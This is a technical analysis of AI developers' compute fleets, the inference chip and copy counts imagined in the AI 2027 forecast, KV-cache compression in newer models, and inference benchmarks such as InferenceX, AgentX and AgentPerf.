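Google's contract with SpaceX gives an idea of the price. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells with about 280,000 H100e. That is $4.50 per H100e-hour, nearly three times the $1.60 that OpenAI was paying at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's short-term compute costs the same, its third-quarter fleet can be estimated in two parts:

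$5.0 billion ÷ ($4.50 × 2,190 hours) = about 0.5 million H100e

$4.9 billion ÷ ($1.05 to $1.60 × 2,190 hours) = 1.4 to 2.1 million H100e

The total is 1.9 to 2.6 million H100e. Applying the low price of $1.05 to the whole bill would give 4.3 million, about twice as many. Known additions support the lower end of the range. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus gained 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's first SpaceX contract, at $1.25 billion a month, would pay for about 380,000 at Google's price. Adding both to the 1.19 million at the end of 2025 gives about 1.8 million by mid-2026.

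Anthropic's compute at the end of December depends largely on SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's two SpaceX contracts cost $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything, and that longer-term contracts add $5.2 billion in the fourth quarter. At the same prices, this spending would pay for 2.4 to 3.2 million H100e. If spending continues to grow fourfold a year from its third-quarter level, the fleet would reach 3.2 to 4.4 million. The fleet will therefore probably be about 3 million H100e.

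The analysts' forecast of 5–6 GW would give Anthropic about 4.7 to 5.7 million H100e at the rate for Nvidia chips and TPUs, which is more than the spending estimate implies. The spending estimate deserves more weight because it uses the prospectus's figures for what Anthropic paid in the autumn, while the analysts' forecast dates from the spring.

### Contracts for 2027

Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion in November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. But some of the contracts last up to 20 years, and only $69.8 billion, or 8% of the total, is due in the twelve months to September 2027.

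Cape Fear Advisors counts about $45.8 billion of that year's payments as being for longer-term capacity. At $1.05 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, this would rent an average of 3.3 to 5.0 million H100e over the year. Full delivery from SpaceX would add about 0.9 million, but either side can end those contracts on 90 days' notice, starting in January and March 2027. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as it becomes available. It also has $213.8 billion in commitments that depend on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to borrow, or that a party can terminate. Nearly all of this falls due after September 2027, so it hardly affects the near-term estimate.

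Capacity announced in gigawatts suggests a larger fleet, but its timing is less certain. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and 5 GW of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. At the H100e per gigawatt of the 2025 Trainium2 and TPU fleets, these would supply 3.8 million and 5.0 million H100e respectively, and newer chips would supply more. The capacity will arrive over several years, and Amazon's target for 2026 was only 1 GW.

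Anthropic is also beginning to arrange data centres of its own. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This arrangement gives Anthropic more control than renting from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own needs first. Anthropic will still be leasing its chips, whereas the leading company in Dean's forecast begins to own its chips.

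OpenAI's internal forecast is for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes 12 GW as an example. The H100e this would provide depends on how many of the new chips are Rubins, since a gigawatt of Rubins supplies about 3.5 million H100e and a gigawatt of GB200s 1.2 million. Starting from 5.5 GW and 6 million H100e at the end of 2026, the possible fleets at the end of 2027 are:

| Chips added in 2027 | 10 GW in total | 12 GW in total |
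|---|---|---|
| All GB200 | 12M | 14M |
| Half GB200, half Rubin, by power | 17M | 22M |
| All Rubin | 22M | 29M |

The table assumes only Nvidia chips, although OpenAI has also agreed to use chips from AMD and Amazon and one of its own design.

OpenAI might not have enough money to reach these figures. At $1.60 an hour, 17 million H100e would cost about $240 billion a year. Even half that price would mean $120 billion a year, more than the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026, which Epoch AI (2026) puts at $105 billion. That revenue had grown 3.5-fold since the start of the year, so such a fleet is still possible. But OpenAI's forecast was public by May, well before SemiAnalysis cut its outlook for chip spending. The lower half of the table's range now looks more likely than the upper half.

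### Comparison with AI 2027's leading company

Dean's forecast gives the leading company's average fleet for each period. Assuming that OpenAI's fleet grows smoothly between year ends, its averages are slightly lower:

| Period | *AI 2027*'s leading company | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 210,000 |
| 2025 | 1M | 0.9M |
| 2026 | 4M | 3.4M (projected) |
| Late 2027 | 15M | 12–22M at year end (projected) |

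OpenAI's fleet has been about 10–15% smaller than Dean forecast, which is well within the error of either estimate. Adding the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models would put it slightly above the forecast. The range for 2027 covers the first two rows of the previous table and includes the 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents that Dean expects at the end of that year, so the forecast remains plausible.

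Anthropic's fleet would match Dean's figure less closely. If it grows from 1.2 to 3 million H100e during 2026, it will average about 2 million, half of Dean's figure. Dean's leading company is the developer that is ahead in AI, which may not be the one with the most chips.

### The share of the world's chips

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of the 16 million in operation worldwide. All five developers had about 6.1 million, or 38%. If chips took longer to install, the world total would be smaller and these shares would be larger. They would rise less than the total fell, though, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

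It is less clear who used the rest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but ownership doesn't show how the chips were used. Epoch AI suggests that some of the remaining compute may have gone to recommendation systems, smaller developers of language models, open-weight models that anyone can run, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

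The unused share lets the leading developers grow faster than the supply of chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world's stock triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

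Later figures make the illustration more extreme. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate Josh You estimates for chip sales, and the two companies still quadrupled theirs each year, their share of it would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to 47% two years later. They would then have 47 million H100e, costing about $660 billion a year at $1.60 an hour each.

The companies' own plans are far more modest. At the end of 2026, OpenAI would have about 6 million H100e and Anthropic 3 million, together roughly 23% of the world's operating stock. If OpenAI reached 17 million a year later and Anthropic 6 million, their share of a world stock of 100 million would still be 23%. Through 2027, the two companies are therefore more likely to be limited by money than by the number of chips they could take over from other users.

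Taking over those chips may be difficult. Cloud customers hold many of them under long contracts, and Meta earns a great deal from the ones it uses to select advertisements. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX show that a developer can do it at a high enough price, but they moved chips from one leading developer to another, so the leading developers' combined share did not increase. If the largest five all try to expand, they will reach the limit sooner than OpenAI and Anthropic would alone, since they start from a combined share of 38%.

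Once the limit is close, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its investment in AI every year, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI thinks doubling investment repeatedly from about $1 trillion in 2027 would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Otherwise the leading fleets would still grow, but more slowly, because even constant investment adds chips every year, and each generation does more arithmetic for the same money.

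## The inference chip imagined in AI 2027

The leading company in the *AI 2027* forecast has an average of 7 million H100e in early 2027 and uses 6% of them, about 400,000, to run AI researchers. Dean calculates that this share could run 300,000 copies of a model at once, each generating 230 tokens per second. The calculation assumes a model with 10 trillion weights and an inference chip that did not exist in 2025, which Dean expected the company to design itself.

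### The chip

Dean calls the chip the 2027-IC and expects TSMC to make it on a 3-nanometre process:

| | 2027-IC | H100, by Dean's figures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon (H100-sized dies) | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Arithmetic (H100e) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Memory bandwidth | 720 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 200 |
| Memory capacity | 17.8 TB | 90 GB | 198 |
| Cost, including the server | $600,000 | $40,000 | 15 |

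Dean assumes that a wafer yields 28 working H100-sized dies, so the chip's 60 dies would take more than two wafers. The "chip" would therefore have to be many pieces of silicon joined together, though Dean doesn't describe how. It has 360 stacks of HBM, six per die, which sit on top of the silicon instead of beside the processor as in current chips. Each stack supplies 2 TB/s, for a total of 720 TB/s.

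The specification lists 17.8 TB of memory, but Dean gives each memory stack 24 GB, and 360 stacks of that size would hold 8.6 TB, about half as much. Stacks of 48 GB would hold 17.3 TB, so the 24 may be a mistake.

The price is low because the company designs the chip itself and doesn't pay another designer's profit margin. Dean puts the manufacturing cost at about $400,000, most of it for memory. If the price of the HBM quadrupled, as Patel said memory prices had by July 2026, manufacturing alone would cost more than $1 million. Cost would still not be the main obstacle. At the original price, 4,000 of the chips cost $2.4 billion, and Dean expects the company to spend $20 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2027.

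For most of the forecast, Dean measures chips by their arithmetic throughput, but here he uses memory bandwidth. Bandwidth usually limits decode, so he considers a fleet's total bandwidth the most direct measure of how much text it can generate. This change doubles the company's estimated capacity, because its 400,000 H100e are equivalent to 4,000 of the imagined chips, which together have the bandwidth of 800,000 H100s.

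That doubling comes entirely from the imagined chip. Nvidia's GB200 and Rubin GPUs have less bandwidth per H100e than the H100. The company's 400,000 H100e would be about 158,000 GB200s, with 44% of the bandwidth that Dean assumes, or about 45,000 Rubins (counted by their 8-bit rate), with 30% of it. The same 300,000 copies would then generate roughly 100 tokens per second on GB200s or 70 on Rubins, instead of 230.

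The timing is also doubtful. Dean expects AI systems to help design such chips during 2027, but in the calculation the company already has 4,000 of them in the first quarter. For early 2027, the chip serves more as a unit for measuring compute than as a forecast of deliveries.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Dean estimates the model's size from the amount of computation used to train it. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would be 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and Dean assumes that the number of weights grows with the square root of training computation. GPT-4o has an estimated 200 billion active weights, so the model would have 200 billion × √1,000, or 6.3 trillion, but Dean uses 10 trillion. The largest models of 2026 seem to be smaller than either figure. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) places Anthropic's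 Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same range.

At 4 bits each, 10 trillion weights fill 5 TB. A single 2027-IC can hold them with 12.8 TB to spare. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other uses and leaves 11 TB for the KV caches of the copies. The number of copies then depends on how much cache each one needs. Dean assumes a model with 250 layers that are 50,000 numbers wide, and an average text of 20,000 tokens:

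250 × 50,000 × 2 (keys and values) × 0.5 bytes × 0.1 = 1.25 megabytes per token

1.25 megabytes × 20,000 tokens = 25 gigabytes per copy

11 TB ÷ 25 gigabytes = 440 copies per chip

The factor of 0.1 accounts for grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values.

To write one token for each of the 440 copies, the chip reads the weights once and every copy's cache once:

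720 TB/s ÷ (5 TB + 11 TB) = 45 tokens per second

A thousand chips would run 440,000 copies at this speed, which is about as many copies as the memory can hold.

At the other extreme, the company spreads one set of weights over ten chips and serves only ten copies with it. The ten chips read in parallel, and the caches add little to the weights:

10 × 720 TB/s ÷ (5 TB + 0.25 TB) = about 1,350 tokens per second

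Each copy is now 30 times as fast, but 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies. Total output falls to a fifteenth of its previous level, because the chips still read all 5 TB of weights at every step but use them for only ten copies. Dean doesn't spread the model further, since the chips would then spend too much time passing data to each other.

### The figures for early 2027

Dean expects the company to choose a point between these extremes, with no strong preference for speed or for numbers. The 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second are such a point, but Dean does not publish the settings behind them. The following reconstruction reproduces both numbers, with four chips for each set of weights and a batch of 300 copies:

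5 TB + 300 × 25 gigabytes = 12.5 TB read per step

4 × 720 TB/s ÷ 12.5 TB = 230 tokens per second

4,000 chips ÷ 4 × 300 = 300,000 copies

Dean may have used other settings, but few would fit. With 300,000 copies and the same assumptions about the model, three chips per set of weights would give 203 tokens per second, and five would give 250.

With these settings, memory capacity hardly matters. The weights and caches take up 12.5 TB, while four chips have 71 TB by the specification or 35 TB by the smaller count of the stacks. The discrepancy would matter a lot at the slow extreme, where a chip with 8.6 TB could hold only about 70 copies instead of 440.

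### Limits other than bandwidth

Dean's calculation leaves out arithmetic, on the usual assumption that it isn't the bottleneck when a model writes text. With batches this large, it can be. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so the 300 copies on four chips would need:

2 × 10 trillion × 300 × 230 = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

Four chips of 100 H100e each can do 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 8 bits. To write 230 tokens per second, the copies would need 1.7 times that rate, so even at the chips' peak they could write only about 130. If the chips ran twice as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, the copies could reach 230, but only if the chips ran continuously at 87% of their peak. The slow extreme also falls short, because a single chip serving 440 copies would reach 22 tokens per second in 8-bit arithmetic, half of Dean's 45.

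These figures apply to a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic. Dean describes the 10 trillion weights as "dense-equivalent", meaning that the model costs as much to run as a dense one of that size. Dean's example has 20 trillion weights, of which 2.5 trillion are active, so it needs a quarter of the arithmetic of a dense model with 10 trillion weights. But its weights fill 10 TB, and 300 copies working on different texts would use nearly all of the experts. The chips would have to read 17.5 TB per step, which gives 165 tokens per second.

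Recent models are much sparser. The larger version of the Chinese model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token. A model with 10 trillion weights and the same sparsity would need only about 5% of the chips' peak arithmetic. Bandwidth would then be the main limit, as Dean assumes, and 230 tokens per second would be possible. The forecast is therefore most plausible if the 10 trillion figure counts all of the model's weights.

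Communication between chips also takes time. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models the same trade-off between speed and cost, but includes network bandwidth and delays as well as arithmetic and memory. Dean acknowledges leaving out the network factors and is fairly confident that they would not change the results much.

That confidence is hard to justify for the fast extreme. At 1,350 tokens per second, the chips have 0.74 milliseconds for each token, or 3 microseconds for each of the 250 layers, and reading the weights and caches already takes all of that time. Chips that split each layer usually exchange results twice per layer. If every exchange added one microsecond, the speed would fall from 1,350 to about 800 tokens per second. At the 230 tokens per second estimated for early 2027, each layer has 17 microseconds, so the same delay would reduce the speed only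 to about 205.

### Precision and the length of the text

Dean's results table describes the model as 8-bit, but the calculation uses 4 bits for both the weights and the cache. Using 8 bits throughout would double the data per step to 25 TB and halve the speed. DeepSeek's 2026 models support the 4-bit assumption, since DeepSeek-V4 stores its expert weights in 4 bits and a later version also stores most of its cache in 4 bits.

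The assumed text length matters more. An average of 20,000 tokens is short for an AI agent, which keeps adding files, instructions and results to its context as it works. In the coding sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input. At that length, each copy in Dean's calculation needs a cache of 178 gigabytes instead of 25:

5 TB + 300 × 178 gigabytes = 58 TB read per step

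4 × 720 TB/s ÷ 58 TB = about 50 tokens per second

The table below changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the number of copies at 300,000. The 88,000-token case uses the median that Quilici and colleagues report for their tests with DeepSeek-V4.

| Assumptions | Data read per step | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's: 4 bits, 20,000 tokens | 12.5 TB | 230 |
| Weights in 8 bits, cache in 4 | 17.5 TB | 165 |
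| Weights and cache in 8 bits | 25 TB | 115 |
| 88,000 tokens | 38 TB | 76 |
| 142,000 tokens | 58 TB | 49 |
| 142,000 tokens, cache a tenth as large | 10.3 TB | 279 |
| 2.8 trillion weights, 20,000 tokens | 8.9 TB | 324 |

With long texts, the company could keep the speed at 230 tokens per second only by running about 42,000 copies instead of 300,000. Larger batches would not help, because the copies in a batch share each read of the weights, but each copy's cache has to be read separately. The caches take up more memory than the 5 TB of weights at 200 copies with 20,000 tokens each, or at 28 copies with 142,000 tokens each.

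Memory capacity also starts to matter at this length. The 58 TB still fits on four chips with 17.8 TB each. If each chip had only 8.6 TB, four would have room for about 125 copies after Dean's allowance for other uses, so the company would have to cut the number of copies by more than half. Using both long texts and 8-bit numbers would bring the data to 117 TB, too much for four chips at either capacity.

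### How newer models shrink the cache

Dean's estimate of 1.25 megabytes of cache per token at 4 bits seems reasonable for the designs common in early 2025. At 16 bits, it would be 5 megabytes. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates 0.52 megabytes per token at 16 bits for Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta. Dean's model has 25 times as many weights as Llama-3.1-405B and about ten times as much cache per token.

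Model designers have since found several ways to store less. In the original form of attention, each head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share them. Llama-3-70B uses this method and has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Dean's factor of 0.1 assumes slightly more sharing.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short list of numbers per layer. During attention, the model expands this list back into keys and values or uses it directly. In DeepSeek-V2 the list has 576 numbers. With 60 layers and 2 bytes per number, the cache takes 69,120 bytes per token, about a fifth as much as Llama-3-70B's.

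Both designs still store something for every token in every layer. DeepSeek-V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens into one. In some layers, the model then reads only the merged entries most relevant to the token it is writing. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. At a million tokens, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model needs 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. Reading only selected entries saves further bandwidth but doesn't free any memory, because the model may need the other entries for the next token.

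*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shrinks the cache further by letting groups of layers share one and storing it in 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, a quarter of the figure for the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model and 1/437 of the figure for DeepSeek's first model. Each layer also keeps its own fixed-size record of the most recent tokens.

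A cache about seven times smaller than Dean assumed would be enough to restore 230 tokens per second at 142,000 tokens. DeepSeek's newest design, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reduces the cache by much more than that. Its main network has 552 billion weights, about an eighteenth of Dean's 10 trillion. If the cache grew in proportion to the weights, a model of Dean's size would need 16 kilobytes per token, and 300 copies with 142,000 tokens each would need only 0.7 TB. The four chips would then generate about 500 tokens per second for each copy, if arithmetic and communication were fast enough. Longer texts therefore don't undermine the forecast for a company that uses such a design.

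Compression can make a model worse. *Position* (2026), a paper that treats inference as turning energy into tokens, counts these designs as efficiency gains only if output quality stays the same. Singh finds that simple methods lose quality increasingly fast below 4 bits, and that methods that permanently discard tokens can fail abruptly when a task depends on one of them. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from the 4-bit format. It avoids some of the damage by training its models with the compressed cache from the start, and companies cannot get the same results by only compressing the cache of a finished model.

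### From 300,000 copies to 600,000

Dean expects both the number of copies and their speed to roughly double during 2027. The last two rows of this table extend the reconstruction to the later quarters. They assume that the number of sets of weights stays at 1,000, with each set spread over more chips as the fleet grows, and that the cache stays at 25 gigabytes per copy.

| 2027 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
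|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined chips | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Weights in the model | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, Dean | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Tokens per second, reconstructed | 230 | 288 | 384 | 450 |
| The same with 10 trillion weights | 230 | 288 | 329 | 360 |

The reconstruction comes within 7% of Dean's figures in every quarter. It suggests that most of the increase in output comes from more chips and larger batches, rather than from the shrinking model. The fleet's total output rises 3.7-fold over the year, from 69 million to 258 million tokens per second. The number of chips grows 2.5-fold, and larger batches produce more tokens each time the weights are read. Together these would raise output about 3.1-fold even if the model stayed at 10 trillion weights. The smaller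 model adds the remaining factor of 1.2, which is about a third of the increase in speed and a fifth of the increase in output.

The contribution is small because caches, not weights, already make up most of what the chips read. But a smaller model would normally also have a smaller cache. If Dean's model were cut to 2 trillion weights by reducing its width and number of layers in equal proportion, its cache would shrink to about 8.5 gigabytes per copy. The 600,000 copies could then each generate nearly 1,200 tokens per second, almost three times Dean's figure.

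Dean assumes this shrinkage because AI systems in the scenario speed up research and find ways to fit more ability into fewer weights. Dean also estimates that the human brain is equivalent to a dense model of about 1 trillion weights, and expects that AI systems could become more efficient than the brain. DeepSeek's results make part of this plausible. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is comparable to DeepSeek-V4 in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the weights. It still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. It also caught up with an existing model, whereas in Dean's forecast the most capable model in the world becomes five times smaller within the year while advancing from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligence.

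The summary of Dean's forecast gives rounder and much larger numbers for the end of 2027, about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Dean equates that speed with 500 words per second, or about 670 tokens at the usual three-quarters of a word per token. The table's 430 tokens per second come to about 320 words, or 32 times human speed. Because the summary has both more copies and faster ones, they would produce 2.6 times as much text in total as those in the table.

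Ten thousand of the imagined chips could not produce that much with a cache of 25 gigabytes per copy, because reading the caches alone would limit a million copies to 288 tokens per second each. With the smaller cache of 8.5 gigabytes, bandwidth would allow about 750, so the summary's claim is possible if the cache shrinks along with the model. A dense model of 2 trillion weights would still need about 135% of the chips' peak 8-bit arithmetic, so the model would also have to be sparse or use 4-bit arithmetic. The table's 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second need neither the smaller cache nor more arithmetic than the chips can do.

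## Benchmarks and an index made for inference

H100-equivalents and Dean's bandwidth units each rate a chip by one figure from its specifications. Analysts can instead rate a chip by how much of a whole job, such as running coding agents, it can do. Epoch AI models this in its Inference Performance Index. SemiAnalysis measures it with a benchmark called InferenceX, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, measures it with one called AgentPerf. Both benchmarks replay recorded agent sessions on real chips.

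### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Bogaart and colleagues explain that Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve far more than arithmetic speed suggests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Li models how much of the same workload each chip can handle and states the result as a multiple of the result for Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell GPU that comes in racks of 72.

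By this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work but only 2.5 times its 8-bit arithmetic throughput, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). The GB300's other main specifications are also far less than 25 times better, with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth (8 TB/s) and 3.6 times the memory (288 GB).

A simplified calculation, much cruder than Li's model, suggests how these gains can multiply. A model with 1.6 trillion weights takes up 800 GB at 4 bits each. It needs at least two H100 servers of eight GPUs, while a GB300 rack can spread it over 72. If each copy has to write 60 tokens per second, the chips have 16.7 milliseconds per token to read the weights and the caches:

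| Per GPU | 16 H100s | 72 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the weights | 50 GB | 11 GB |
| Memory left for caches | 30 GB | 277 GB |
| Time to read the weights | 14.9 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Cache it can read in the remaining time | 5.8 GB | 122 GB |

The H100s spend most of each step reading weights, so the GB300 can serve about 21 times as many copies per GPU.

Spreading the weights over more H100s would narrow the gap in theory, but the chips have to exchange results in every layer, and the H100's fast links usually connect only the eight GPUs in a server. The index therefore includes communication, and gives a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which has the same silicon but comes in servers of eight.

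In a second analysis, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales and found that the world's agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. On average, each H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

Two fleets with the same forecast total in H100e can therefore have very different capacities. A million H100s and 400,000 GB300s both count as 1 million H100e, but by the index the GB300s can do ten times as much agentic work. Counting chips by memory bandwidth, as Dean does for running agents, would also miss most of this difference, since each GB300 has only 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100.

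Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. The Hoppers supplied 37% of the fleet's H100e. But if the Hoppers performed as well as H100s and the Blackwells as well as GB300s, the Hoppers supplied only about 6% of the fleet's capacity to run agents.

The error also grows with time. If both of Li's growth rates continued from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, the world's H100e would grow 6.8-fold and its inference capacity 21-fold. Multiplying the number of agents an average H100e could run in 2025 by the 2027 H100e total would therefore give an answer about three times too low.

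The gap between the two rates may not last that long, because part of it comes from replacing Hopper with Blackwell. Once Blackwell racks make up most of the stock, adding more of them raises both measures equally. Inference capacity would then grow faster than arithmetic capacity only if the next chips improved inference more. A Rubin counts as 3.5 GB300s by 8-bit arithmetic, and in Nvidia's first tests its advantage when running agents was well above 3.5 times, so the gap could persist through 2027.

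The factor of 25 also applies only to agentic work. For training and for prefill of new text, H100e remains the better unit.

### What InferenceX and AgentX measure

SemiAnalysis started InferenceX in 2025 under the name InferenceMAX. The first version sent models single requests of fixed length, for example 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which Quilici and colleagues describe as a test of long coding sessions. The whole benchmark runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips, which draw about 2 megawatts.

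AgentX uses 393 sessions between SemiAnalysis staff and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each session contains at least 20 requests, and in 44% of the sessions the agent started subagents to work on parts of the task. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, or about 320 input tokens per output token.

SemiAnalysis replaces all the text in the published recordings, including prompts and code, with an identifier for each block of 64 tokens, so the recordings still show where one request repeats the beginning of another. During a test, software fills the blocks with made-up coding text and sends the requests in their original order, including the pauses while the agent used its tools. Each session starts from a random point between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, so that the caches are already full when the measurement begins. The measurement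 lasts an hour for each number of simultaneous agents.

Made-up text can distort the results of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, because the drafts might be right unusually often or rarely. SemiAnalysis therefore uses a separate test to measure how many drafted tokens each model accepts, then imposes that number on the replay.

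Most of an agent's input repeats earlier text, so a system that has kept the cache for that text can skip most of the prefill. In one test with the Chinese model MiniMax M3, at most 96% of the input could be reused, which would leave about 5,700 tokens to process in a 142,000-token request. But one GB200 configuration reused only 28.8%, because it sent sessions to GPUs that did not hold their caches. At that rate, the chips would have to process about 101,000 tokens for the same request, although their H100e count would be the same.

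Memory capacity also affects reuse. The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200, but when serving DeepSeek-V4, a B300 server had room for the caches of 43 million tokens, nearly twice the 22 million that fit on a B200 server. The weights take up the same space on both, so all the extra memory goes to caches. With 384 agents, 91% of the input was already cached in the B300 server's GPU memory. With 196 agents, the B200 server had 73% in GPU memory and fetched nearly another 20% of the input from its slower ordinary memory.

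### The curve between speed and throughput

InferenceX plots a curve for each chip, with speed per user on one axis and total output per chip on the other. Each point is the best configuration SemiAnalysis has found at that speed. Operators choose where on the curve to run. A service for overnight jobs can accept slow responses for cheap tokens, while someone waiting for a coding agent may pay for speed.

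Nvidia's results on MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, show how large the tradeoff between total output and speed per user can be. With 1,536 requests at once, a Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second in total, but each user got only 32 per second, and one request in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token. With five requests at once, Nexithon Technologies reports, each user got 161 tokens per second and the first token usually came within 0.2 seconds, but total output fell to 804 tokens per second.

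The curves of two chips are rarely parallel, so the lead of one over the other depends on the speed. For GLM 5.3, another open Chinese model, SemiAnalysis compares the GB300 with AMD's MI355X at three points:

| GLM 5.3 on AgentX | Slowest per user | Middle | Fastest per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, tokens per second per chip | 17,187 | 9,535 | 5,558 |
| MI355X, tokens per second per chip | 9,599 | 5,720 | 4,325 |
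| GB300's lead in output | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| GB300, cost per million tokens | $0.037 | $0.067 | $0.115 |
| MI355X, cost per million tokens | $0.043 | $0.073 | $0.096 |

The GB300 always produces more per chip, but at the fastest point its tokens cost 20% more.

Leads of 20 times or more appear where one chip's curve is close to zero. In the calculation with 1.6 trillion weights, the GB300 can serve about 6 times as many copies per GPU as the H100 at 40 tokens per second and 21 times as many at 60. Above 67 tokens per second, the 16 H100s can't serve any copies at that speed, because reading the weights alone takes too long. In practice the drop is less abrupt, since a small batch reads only some of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model.

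In an AgentX comparison using the Chinese model Qwen3.5 and the same serving software, SGLang, on both makers' chips, Nvidia led AMD by more than 20 times at 90 tokens per second per user. Even closely related chips can rank differently at different speeds. In the fixed-length test with DeepSeek-V4, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* shows the B200 3% ahead of the newer B300 at 75 tokens per second but behind it at 100. AMD's MI355X produced 64% less than the B200 at 75.

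At the highest speeds, even memory bandwidth stops being the limit. Eight B200s can together read 64 TB/s, and they must read about 21 GB to generate each GLM-5 token for a single user, so their bandwidth would allow about 3,000 tokens per second. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, GPUs are much slower than this because they lose time starting and synchronising many small programs for each token.

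The largest multiples in vendors' announcements come from favourable points on these curves. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300. NVIDIA gives this figure for DeepSeek-V4 at 160 tokens per second. On MLPerf Endpoints, Rubin had an 11-fold lead per kilowatt with Kimi K3 at about 50 tokens per second.

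That comparison also depends on whether output is measured per GPU or per watt. In the figures from NVIDIA (2026), Rubin's output per GPU was 28 times the GB300's, but each Rubin also had about two and a half times as much power. The figures are for 32 Rubin GPUs serving 1,024 requests and 48 GB300s serving only 48. With one request per GPU, the GB300 was close to the lowest output per GPU on its curve.

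The performance gap between chips can also depend on model size. NVIDIA says the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's performance per megawatt with DeepSeek-V4, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits, which is more than the memory of an eight-H200 server, so operators have to spread the model over several servers.

AgentX's measurements are broadly consistent with the size of the gap in Epoch AI's index. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 had 12 times the H100's performance per dollar with Qwen3.5, and the gap per chip would be larger because a B300 costs more. But racks did not always have the advantage that the index gives them. With MiniMax M3, servers of eight B200s or B300s performed better per dollar than racks of 72, partly because the software that distributes requests became a bottleneck and engineers had not yet tuned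 MiniMax M3 for large groups of chips. Li's model therefore better reflects what the hardware could do, while the benchmark better reflects what operators get from it at a given time.

### AgentPerf's count of agents per megawatt

AgentPerf reduces the curve to a few points by fixing the quality of service. It counts how many agents a system can run at once before their responses become too slow and divides that number by the power the chips draw.

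The agents replay recorded attempts to solve problems in public code repositories. Sessions have up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 tokens of input, far fewer than AgentX's median of 142,000. At the lowest of three service levels for DeepSeek-V4, three quarters of the requests must run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95% must receive their first token within 10 seconds. The middle level requires 60 tokens per second and a first token within 5 seconds, and the highest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the highest number that still passes.

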